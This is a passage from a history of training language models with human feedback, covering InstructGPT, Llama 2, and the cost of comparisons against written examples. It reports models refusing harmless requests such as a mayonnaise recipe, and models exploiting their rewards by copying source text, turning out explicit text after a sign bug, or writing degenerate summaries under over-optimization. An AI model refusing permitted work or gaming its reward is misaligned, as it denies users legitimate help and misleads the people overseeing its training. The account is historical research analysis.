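Three years after Choshen and colleagues' paper, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) reported that there was still little consensus on whether the method was worth considering at all, compared with collecting more examples for supervised training. Ramamurthy and colleagues thought part of the problem was that researchers had no common software or tests, so they released a library, RL4LMs, and a benchmark of seven tasks, including summarization, translation, question answering and dialogue. Their models were small, with 117 million parameters for one task and 220 million for the others.

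Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that the size of the vocabulary was a core cause of instability. Researchers had developed most reinforcement learning algorithms on problems with far fewer possible actions than the 32,000 or 50,000 tokens of a language model. Their own algorithm, NLPO, is a version of PPO that samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. A periodically updated copy of the policy is used to choose the set. NLPO therefore rules out unlikely tokens, which is nearly the opposite of what Choshen and colleagues had recommended. They wanted more exploration, so that the model would find good tokens it considered unlikely.

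NLPO did better than PPO on all seven tasks by automatic measures when both started from a supervised model, and human raters agreed on the five tasks they judged. This makes the vocabulary explanation plausible but does not confirm it, because the restriction also keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself. Ramamurthy and colleagues thought this extra constraint was probably the main reason for the improvement.

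The results were mixed on the question in their title. By their summary of the automatic measures, reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training on only two of the seven tasks, continuing a film review in a positive tone and making conversation. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning beat supervised training alone on six of the seven, but human raters preferred the combination on only three of five tasks.

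The old failures persisted. On the film reviews, PPO without a KL penalty raised the sentiment score from 0.60 to 0.84, but perplexity under a separate language model rose from 34 to 42, which suggests the text became less natural. Where the pretrained model was bad at a task, the penalty hurt by keeping the policy close to a bad starting point. On two such tasks, writing a sentence from given concepts and describing a table, the policy learned to copy parts of its input. Starting with supervised training fixed this, as it had for MIXER seven years earlier.

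Small technical choices could also determine whether training worked. Dropout, a routine technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, often made the loss diverge. Giving every token in a review full credit for the final score, instead of discounting the credit for earlier tokens, left sentiment about the same but made the text noticeably less natural. In translation, a model could get high rewards in training but low test scores if the sampling method changed between training and use.

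The most favourable result came when Ramamurthy and colleagues tested whether a fixed data budget is better spent on labels that improve the reward or on more example texts to imitate. For the film reviews, they trained a sentiment classifier on a tenth of the labelled data and used its output as the reward. PPO reached a sentiment score of 0.60, against 0.54 for the supervised model, and they reported that a learned reward could beat supervised training on five times as much data. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because the same kind of classifier, trained on all the labels, scored the final reviews, and only the reward-trained models had optimized anything like that score. But human raters also preferred the reward-trained reviews to the supervised ones, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain the whole gain.

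## The experiments that persuaded the laboratories, 2019 to 2022

While translation researchers were debating whether the reward had any effect, a small group at OpenAI was training language models on rewards learned from human choices. Several of its members came from reinforcement learning and AI safety rather than from translation or summarization. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others had shown in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that simulated robots and programs playing Atari games could learn from people's comparisons of their behavior. The group trained its models with PPO, an algorithm that John Schulman and others at OpenAI had developed for robots and games.

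Ziegler and colleagues turned to language because proposals for supervising more capable AI systems, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, need people and models to exchange complicated ideas in words. They knew the failures of the earlier work and cited Paulus and colleagues' finding that training on ROUGE can damage summaries, but they blamed the reward, not reinforcement learning.

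The safety researchers cared about tasks for which nobody could supply good reference outputs or write a formula for measuring success, so they would have learned little from a tie on a translation benchmark.

### Summarizers that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It already wrote fluent English, so training avoided the problem that had kept REINFORCE from learning from a random start. Each PPO run sampled two million texts.

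"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) first tested how many judgements its method needs by replacing the human judge with a classifier that rated how positive a passage sounded. After 20,000 to 60,000 choices by this simulated judge, a small version of GPT-2 scored almost as well as one trained directly on the classifier's ratings. The method also needed a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its pretrained version. Without it, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

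Five thousand choices by human labelers were enough to train a model to continue book passages cheerfully. Labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and a model trained for vivid description beat the original 86% of the time. Collecting 20,000 choices brought no clear gain. Labelers also preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained using the classifier 77% of the time. The classifier had learned from product reviews, which may be a poor guide to what makes a story happy.

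Summarization took 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, one of news articles and one of posts from the website Reddit. This is how often labelers preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning alone:

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model, then reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
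| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post. It had learned to copy rather than to summarize well. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It did this with some skill, beginning 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words but almost never doing so when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi".

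The one real advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. The supervised model was accurate in 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so training reinforced copying as the easiest way to be accurate.

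That doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries by human writers. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were not judging what the researchers had meant them to judge. Someone who mainly checks whether a summary matches the text can work quickly, and copied sentences always pass. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 61% of the time, against 25% by chance. A researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time, according to the paper's appendix. (The main text gives 46%, which the appendix lists as the agreement between labelers.)

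In one sense the training had worked. PPO reliably trained the model to produce what the labelers rewarded, and the fault lay in the labels. An accident during the project showed this more clearly. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce the text people liked least. This would usually have resulted in gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural English. Because labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

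The team blamed much of its trouble with labels on how it had collected them. Labelers judged the policy's latest outputs while it trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during that process. By the time quality checks identified a careless labeler, that person's choices might already have affected the reward. Collecting the data in batches between training runs would leave time to check it.

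Results also seemed to vary between runs, as Henderson and colleagues had found in robotics. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Repeating runs with fresh human labels was expensive, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that some of the differences in their results could be noise.

### Better judgements of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, changed how they collected labels. They sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far. Labelers received paid training and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and the team dismissed the worst performers. Labelers also wrote down what each summary seemed to say before they read the post and compared the two summaries, which exposed summaries that made sense only to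 someone who had read the post. On a subset of two-way choices, labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The team trained only on Reddit posts, about two thirds of them about relationships, and chose posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. The policy began as a model trained by supervised learning on those summaries. The team trained the reward model on a dataset that grew to 64,832 comparisons.

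Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size.

Part of this result came from length, because reinforcement learning had made the summaries longer and a longer summary can cover more of the post. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each human choice from which systems had written the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then calculated what the preference would have been at equal length. This lowered the larger policy's result by about 5 points, to around 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model.

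The improvement would not have shown up in ROUGE, the metric earlier researchers had used as a reward, because the new policies scored slightly below the supervised models on it. When labelers compared two summaries by a supervised model, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For two summaries by the policy trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

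The policies also worked on news articles, although they had been trained to summarize only Reddit posts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy averaged 5.25, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model trained on Reddit. A supervised model trained on news scored 5.40, but its summaries were almost twice as long. These results are good evidence that the policies had learned something more general than the habits of Reddit users. But the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, higher than any of these models, so the news ratings are an imperfect measure of skill at summarizing.

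### Keeping training steady, and pushing it too far

The separate value function was one of two precautions against instability that came from experience with the earlier project. In a direct test by Stiennon and colleagues, it earned clearly more reward than the shared network of 2019, though it used more memory. Separating the networks also let them start the value function as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to judge summaries.

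The other was the KL penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0.05 in the main runs. The larger policy ended at a KL divergence of 14 from its supervised start, a modest change to a model that could already write. In a 40-token summary, each token the policy chose had become, on a geometric average, about 1.4 times as likely as before.

The team then used an earlier reward model and weakened the penalty to see how far optimization could go. People liked the summaries better at first, but with more optimization the improvement stopped and then reversed, while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. At a divergence of about 250, which for 40 tokens means a probability ratio of around 500 per token, the summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable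 compromise offer???" Summaries of posts about a roommate, an employer's replacement and a reluctant gymnast used nearly identical sentences, most of them ending in a misspelled plea for help.

Those summaries showed over-optimization and some of the sameness seen in a collapse, but they still gave the rough gist of each post, so the failure was less complete than critics of reinforcement learning had feared. Training was useful up to a point before it did damage, and developers could stop in time by having people check the outputs.

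### How much of the gain came from reinforcement learning?

The comparison of 61% with 43% does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The supervised models imitated summaries that ordinary Reddit users had written at the end of their posts, while the reinforcement learning policies also learned from thousands of hours of judgements by trained labelers. A fair test would have compared the policies with a supervised model trained on excellent summaries written by the same labelers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this but left the test out because it was too expensive.

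They did run one comparison that bears directly on the question. A simple alternative to reinforcement learning is to sample $N$ answers from the supervised model, score them with the reward model and keep the best. This method, called best-of-$N$, requires no further training of the policy. Its divergence from the supervised model is easy to calculate:

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 512$ this is 5.2, much less than the larger PPO policy's 14. When best-of-$N$ and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries similar in quality, though the paper gives no figures.

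The result suggests that much of the improvement came from the reward model. Reinforcement learning trained the policy to write a good summary on the first attempt, which removed the need to generate several hundred and select the best. This was a large practical benefit, but it does not mean that the policy wrote better summaries than selection could find.

Best-of-$N$ also allowed a cleaner test of the rewards. The researchers selected among samples from the same 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, once by ROUGE and once by a learned reward model. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner and at a much lower level of human preference. The policy and the optimization method were the same, so the difference must have come from the reward. This result supports the safety team's interpretation of the failures of the 2010s, at least for summarization.

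The paper's acknowledgements list Alex Irpan among the people who commented on it. Two years earlier he had written an essay advising most people not to use deep reinforcement learning, so his inclusion is a small sign that opinion was changing.

### From summaries to instructions

The next step was to train a general assistant. Schulman described the motive in a 2022 interview with the podcast TalkRL. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released in 2020, was impressively clever but hard to use, because it was trained only to imitate text. Schulman was still interested in reinforcement learning but had come to think there was more to do than solve its benchmarks. A programmer writes the reward for a benchmark, but in real use people have to look at what the model did and decide whether it was good.

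*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this into the method that later developers copied. Its models, called InstructGPT, were trained in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gave a reward model many comparisons to learn from, since nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs. Finally, PPO trained the model from the first stage to earn a high score from the reward model, with a KL penalty on every token.

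Even the largest policy used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters. Training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which also made it a worse starting point for the value function. Reward models are trained by supervised learning, so the policy gradient was not the only source of instability in the pipeline.

In the best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples to help it follow instructions. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, showed similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the quirks of the first group.

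These figures measure the whole recipe, including the demonstrations. The contribution of reinforcement learning shows in the comparison with the supervised model from the first stage, which the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat 73% of the time. This was the clearest sign yet that training on a reward could improve a large, general model in a way that people noticed, whereas Google's raters had seen no difference in 2016.

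It is still not a clean measurement. Ouyang and colleagues used different prompts at each stage:

| Stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The test used prompts from other customers. Almost nine in ten of the supervised model's training prompts came from contractors, who had written many of them from templates, while the later stages used mostly or entirely customer prompts like those in the test. InstructGPT therefore had more data, more relevant data and many more human judgements than the supervised model. Reinforcement learning must account for some of its 73%, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

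Another comparison in the paper shows how much data alone can matter. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. These models won only 30% and 27% of the time against the supervised model trained on about 13,000 prompts. All three used supervised training on the same base model, and choosing better examples made about as much difference as the step from the supervised model to InstructGPT. Schulman similarly said in the TalkRL interview that the quality of preference data often matters more than details of the algorithm.

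A fairer comparison would have been with a model trained to imitate the answers that labelers ranked highest, so that both methods used the same judgements. Ouyang and colleagues mentioned that others could try this kind of training. OpenAI had already seen a case where reinforcement learning added little. *WebGPT* (2021) described a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering questions. The researchers tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-$N$, and their best model combined supervised fine-tuning with best-of-$N$, without reinforcement learning.

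### What the models forgot

Reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at some tasks that language researchers had traditionally cared about. Its scores fell on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid a method that made their models less capable.

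Their remedy was to mix some of the original pretraining into reinforcement learning. The policy then maximized

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $R$ is the usual reward after the KL penalty, $z$ is a piece of text from the pretraining corpus $D$, and $\gamma$ sets how much that text counts. The added term is ordinary next-token prediction. Researchers at Google and Salesforce had likewise kept some supervised loss in the mixture years earlier, though they used it to protect the quality of the outputs on the task itself.

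The mixture reduced the performance losses on every dataset and hardly changed labelers' preferences. HellaSwag scores even rose above GPT-3's, but reading comprehension and translation did not fully recover. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well, because it lowered reward considerably and still left reading scores below their old level. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does not directly protect abilities those prompts don't require, whereas the pretraining text involves a much wider range of abilities.

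Other faults came from the reward. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspected that labelers, whose instructions favored humility about uncertain facts, had rewarded hedging too much. On TalkRL, Schulman worried more about such consistent biases than about random disagreement between labelers. A large set of noisy judgements can be as useful as a small clean one, but if people tend to prefer long answers, more data of the same kind will only strengthen the model's tendency to write them.

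The model offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers attributed this answer to the training prompts, few of which contained a false premise. Both examples are very different from the garbled text of 2017. The model was fluent and stable, and its mistakes could often be traced to the data.

### Assistants and ChatGPT

The method spread partly because researchers who had developed it moved to other laboratories. Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2019 experiments, helped to found Anthropic in 2021. Geoffrey Irving, another member of that team, moved to DeepMind. In 2022, each of them co-wrote a paper describing his new company's assistant.

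Anthropic's paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Bai, Jones and colleagues, covered models of up to 52 billion parameters. People chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn, and the researchers updated the reward models and policies with fresh data about once a week. This was a slower version of the continuous collection that had caused so much trouble in 2019. Unlike InstructGPT, the policy was not first trained to imitate human-written answers. It started as a model trained to behave as if a set of sample conversations preceded every prompt, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. The improvement over that starting point therefore did not come from new demonstrations, although it still combines the effects of the algorithm and the preference data.

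Bai and colleagues also found that forgetting depended on model size. After reinforcement learning, their small models did worse on standard language tests, as InstructGPT had, but their large models did better on almost all of them. For a laboratory planning to build larger models, this removed one of the better practical objections to reinforcement learning.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), by Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, introduced DeepMind's assistant, Sparrow. They divided good behavior into separate rules, such as not making threats, and asked raters about one rule at a time. They used reward models trained on these judgements alongside another trained on which replies people preferred. When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Schulman thought separate rules were a promising solution to a problem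 at OpenAI, where the instructions for labelers had grown unwieldy. A single comparison for WebGPT might take half an hour, Schulman told TalkRL, and the training then used only one bit of information from it, which answer was better. The team had also collected ratings of coherence and accuracy, but these added little benefit.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to the announcement, the company trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT but collected the data slightly differently. Contractors wrote both sides of example conversations, and others ranked the model's replies for reinforcement learning. About a million people signed up within five days.

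ChatGPT provides very little evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because it also had a newer base model than the original InstructGPT, a conversational format and a free website, and OpenAI published no comparison that separated their effects. But other companies could now see that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a popular product, and they had a published method for building something similar. A competitor in a hurry had good reason to copy the whole method before finding out which parts were necessary.

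## The argument that judging answers costs less than writing them

Meta, one of those competitors, released Llama 2 in July 2023, a family of language models that other developers could download, including versions trained for chat. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) admitted that many of them had initially preferred paying people to write example answers over using reinforcement learning, because of the "denser signal" that comes from having a target for every token. Reinforcement learning was known for its instability, and to language researchers it seemed "a somewhat shadowy field". By the end of the project, the team thought it was highly effective, particularly given its cost and the time it took.

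### From writing to judging

The argument starts with the people who write the examples. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and some of their answers are poor. A model trained only to imitate them learns from the poor answers too, and it cannot write better than the best annotators.

Comparing two answers is easier than writing one. Touvron and colleagues thought people are probably more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them, so a reward model soon learns to give the poor ones low scores. People can also judge writing they couldn't have produced, just as many people can criticize a painting without being able to paint. If the model writes a better answer than any annotator would have, an annotator can still recognize it.

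Judging answers saves effort because the model writes them. A handwritten example takes up a person's time whether it turns out well or badly, while a sample from the model takes only some computing. Touvron and colleagues compared 180 handwritten examples with samples from their fine-tuned model and were surprised that the samples were often about as good. Another handwritten example would then teach the model little, but another comparison could still show which of its own answers was better. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting handwritten examples at 27,540 and put more of the annotators' effort into comparisons.

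Even an unreliable judge can help a model improve without people writing any answers. Suppose a model gives a poor answer 20% of the time. It writes two answers to each prompt, a judge who is right 80% of the time picks the better one, and the model learns to imitate the chosen answers. The judge's choice matters in the 32% of cases where one answer is good and the other is poor. The share of poor answers falls from 20% to about 10% after one round, and to about 5% after a second.

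Part of this argument is a case for selecting examples carefully. A company can also pay someone to read the human-written examples and throw out the bad ones, and Meta's own results improved when it used several thousand better examples instead of millions from outside sources. The best annotator's skill is not a strict limit on a fine-tuned model either, because the model was also trained on a great deal of good writing during pretraining.

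Touvron and colleagues went further and proposed that language models can write better than people because of reinforcement learning. Their evidence is thin. One of the two works they cite, by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, compared ChatGPT with crowd workers at labelling texts, which is a different skill from writing them.

### A million comparisons and five rounds of training

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every handwritten example. They arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and worked faster. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked how much better the chosen one was. The two answers came from different variants of the model, to make them less alike. Some annotators judged helpfulness and others safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

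Each new version of the policy wrote somewhat differently, so the team collected fresh comparisons of its answers each week to keep the reward models accurate before training the next version.

After supervised fine-tuning, the chat model went through five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to the fourth, the team used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, which uses ordinary supervised training to teach the model to reproduce the answers selected by best-of-$N$. After that, the team also ran PPO on the resulting model. PPO samples only one answer per prompt, but it updates the model after every batch, so each new batch comes from a slightly improved version. Rejection sampling draws all its answers from the same model before training on them. Touvron and colleagues noted that this difference shrinks when the whole procedure is repeated several times, as theirs was.

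Meta did rejection sampling only with the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on the selected answers so that it didn't have to repeat the search for each size. But RLHF-V3, which was trained only on answers from RLHF-V2, became worse at writing rhymes. The team fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions back to the training data.

PPO ran for 200 to 400 steps, or roughly 18 to 37 hours for the largest model at about 330 seconds per step. The slow part was writing the answers, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't require. Meta's software for spreading a model over many processors made writing about 20 times slower, until the engineers gathered the model's parameters on each machine before the model began to write.

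Most of what Touvron and colleagues called reinforcement learning was therefore supervised training on the model's own best answers. It fits the broad definition, because a reward decides which answers become more likely, but it doesn't require training a value function or keeping a policy gradient stable. In *Llama 2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert read Meta's charts as showing that PPO added only a small improvement at the end. Llama 2 is good evidence that comparisons were worth buying, but much weaker evidence that PPO was worth using.

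### How consistent were the judges?

Touvron and colleagues never measured how much their writers varied, so their claim that people compare answers more consistently than they write them was an impression. They did measure how much judges agreed when evaluating the finished models. Three people rated each pair of answers for helpfulness on a seven-point scale. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was lowest when the two models were about equally good.

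As Meta's model improved, its answers became harder to tell apart. Over the 14 batches, annotators marked a growing share of pairs as negligibly different or said they were unsure. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 81% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 55% of the time for these close pairs. The conversations also grew longer, from an average of 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, so annotators had more to read for choices that often carried less information. The reward models were still becoming more accurate as Meta added data, though.

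OpenAI's judges for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons, although a second label would have shown where people disagreed. Comparisons were therefore cheap partly because the researchers accepted noisy ones.

Users soon found that Llama 2's chat model refused harmless requests, such as how to make spicy mayonnaise. Many suspected too much reinforcement learning, and Lambert thought this plausible in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*. If a reward model correctly predicts people's choices only 65% to 75% of the time, long training against it will exaggerate whatever traits it scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues had deliberately produced a more severe form of this over-optimization.

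### Cheap compared with what?

Whether reinforcement learning takes little computing depends on what it is compared with, as the figures for the largest InstructGPT model show. These figures are in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day if it performs a million billion operations per second.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
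| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

Reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning. A university group that could just afford the supervised stage would have found it out of reach. But a company that had already paid for GPT-3 could add it for less than 2% of what it had spent. (The figure of 60 also includes the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in to limit forgetting, so the reward-based part alone cost somewhat less.)

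Ouyang and colleagues compared the cost of human feedback with the cost of training a bigger model. They argued that spending on feedback brought more improvement per dollar, at least for their customers' tasks, because people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses such gains as an estimate of how much more computing a model without the improvement would need in pretraining to perform as well as a model with it. For InstructGPT, the estimate was more than 3,900 times as much for following instructions and more than 130 times as much for some other language tasks, but there was no gain on many standard tests.

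The figure of 3,900 is a little misleading. Pretraining does not aim to make a model follow instructions, so scaling it up is a very inefficient way to achieve that, and almost any direct training would look efficient by comparison. The gain also comes from the whole method, including the handwritten examples. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, had little confidence in any individual estimate, and left out the cost of human labor. They estimated that the training used about 0.31% as much compute as pretraining, well below the 1.8% that OpenAI's own figures give for both stages of its largest model.

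Lambert's textbook calls RLHF "far more costly than simple instruction fine-tuning", in computing, data and time. Lambert and Meta can both be right, because Lambert is comparing total costs, whereas Touvron and colleagues cared about what Meta would gain from additional spending. Once the model wrote about as well as the annotators, Meta had little to gain from more handwritten examples, however cheap. Comparisons can also be cheap individually but expensive in total if a company buys a million of them. Even if a comparison had cost Meta only a tenth as much as a handwritten example, Meta would have spent about five times as much on comparisons as on examples.

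Nobody outside Meta knows what it paid for the comparisons. In July 2023 Lambert estimated from market rates that they had cost more than $20 million, then corrected this to about $8 million because he had confused prompts with conversation turns, of which there were about four per prompt. The summary at the top of the original Interconnects post still puts the cost at $25 million.

The corrected estimate is about $5.60 per comparison. In a follow-up in Interconnects, Lambert estimated that the whole Llama 2 project cost $20 million to $45 million, so the comparisons would have made up about a fifth to two fifths of the total. Touvron and colleagues wrote that the chat models had required "significant computational and annotation resources", which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that the method was cheap.

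Buying comparisons also takes more organization than buying examples. Lambert describes a small contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers data weekly for six weeks. The buyer uses the first batches to correct the instructions and may discard much of that data. Comparisons should involve answers from the current model or a closely related one, and unlike handwritten examples, they become less useful as the model changes. The buyer therefore needs to have everything ready for training before the data arrives.

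According to Lambert, companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons they never used in a finished model. In 2023 he thought that one to three people could produce a good model with supervised fine-tuning, but that RLHF done Meta's way needed at least six to ten. Meta's claim about time therefore applies best to a large company that already has staff and contracts in place.

### Dividing a fixed budget

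A direct test would give two teams the same budget and let one buy example answers and the other comparisons. Meta did not do this, but Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran a similar test with smaller models in *Balancing the Budget*. They trained on up to 20,000 items and varied the split between example answers and comparisons. They did more than a thousand training runs across four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

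Examples alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 items, but larger budgets were better spent mostly on comparisons, often about three for every example. On three of the four tasks, a set of 5,000 items that was one quarter examples did about as well as a set of 20,000 that was three quarters examples.

However, using the whole budget for comparisons was a mistake, above all in mathematics. Before any fine-tuning, the models often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. Comparisons could get them to show some steps but not to use the required format, and their accuracy hardly improved. When Raghavendra and colleagues turned 1,000 of the 10,000 items into examples, the models learned the format and then benefited from the other 9,000 comparisons. Using less than a tenth of the budget for examples improved results on such tasks by 15% to 20%. MIXER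 had needed supervised training first for a similar reason, since a model can't learn much from judgements of answers that are all of the wrong kind.

OpenAI and Meta both relied more on judgments than on written answers, which seems sensible if judging costs less. About 28% of the prompts with human labels for InstructGPT had written answers, and the rest had rankings, each containing several comparisons. Meta had far more data, and only 2% of it was written answers.

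For its main results, *Balancing the Budget* assumes that an example and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested other prices, with examples costing from a fifth as much as comparisons to ten times as much. Comparisons were still the better purchase for larger budgets unless examples were much cheaper.

That makes the result more robust, but it also weakens the idea that comparisons work better because judging is cheap. Raghavendra and colleagues found in earlier work that human-written examples cost $0.50 to $1.00 each and human comparisons cost $0.67, which is hardly a difference. Some comparisons are also slow, like those for WebGPT that took half an hour. In these experiments, comparisons had an advantage mostly because the models learned more from each one.

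The experiments do not show that reinforcement learning is worth its cost. Raghavendra and colleagues trained on the comparisons with DPO and a related method, not with reinforcement learning. They chose models with fewer than 10 billion parameters partly so that they could ignore the cost of computing, which is part of what makes RLHF expensive. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than examples alone.

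### Replacing the human judges

Judging became much cheaper when language models started to do it. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. A model compares two answers against a written principle, such as one against encouraging violence, and chooses the answer that fits it better. These choices, which researchers call AI feedback, replace human choices in RLHF.

Raghavendra and colleagues reported what they paid in February 2025 to have OpenAI's GPT-4o write examples and compare answers. Lambert gives 2026 prices for comparisons.

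| Who does the work | Written example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People, from earlier estimates | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
| People, 2026 | – | $1 or more, sometimes over $10 |
| A strong model, 2026 | – | under $0.01 |

By the 2025 figures, a model's judgement cost about one six-hundredth as much as a person's. At a cent per model judgement, 1.4 million comparisons would cost about $14,000, compared with the $8 million Lambert estimated for Meta's human comparisons. Researchers who could never have hired annotators could now experiment with RLHF. That access did more to spread the method than any saving Meta found in 2023, when it still depended on people.

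Judgements made by language models were already reasonably good by then. Touvron and colleagues asked GPT-4, with no special training, to choose between pairs of answers that their annotators had judged for helpfulness. It agreed with the annotators 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the reward model that Meta had trained on its own comparisons. Both figures are low, partly because so many of the pairs were close, but a lead of under five points is small given how many human judgements Meta had collected. The gap was wider on safety, where GPT-4 agreed 58.1% of the time and Meta's reward model 64.5%.

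A cheap judge can still be a poor choice if its mistakes are all biased in the same direction. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisier than a model's but less biased. Language models tend to prefer their own answers, for example, and Schulman's warning about consistent biases in human judges also applies to models. As a compromise, researchers have tried sending the difficult comparisons to people and leaving the rest to a model.

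Meta had turned to human judgement because it seemed a cheaper way to improve a model than human writing. Three years later, according to Lambert, models' answers have largely replaced handwritten examples in supervised fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, because few people can write better ones in quantity. Leading laboratories still pay for human comparisons, which are expensive, and regard them as an advantage over competitors, even though academic experiments often find that a model's comparisons work about as well.

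Cheaper labels did not reduce the computation PPO required, which was high even before reasoning models made reinforcement learning runs much longer. Anyone with a few hundred dollars could now buy a useful set of comparisons, but needed a simpler way to train on them.

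## The case for doing without reinforcement learning

In 2023, many groups outside the large companies doubted that they needed reinforcement learning, or even comparisons between answers. University teams had turned Meta's LLaMA models into passable chatbots such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala using only supervised fine-tuning on example answers, usually called instruction tuning. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) described a common view that supervised fine-tuning was simple and easy to reproduce, while RLHF was unstable and so hard to implement that few open versions existed.

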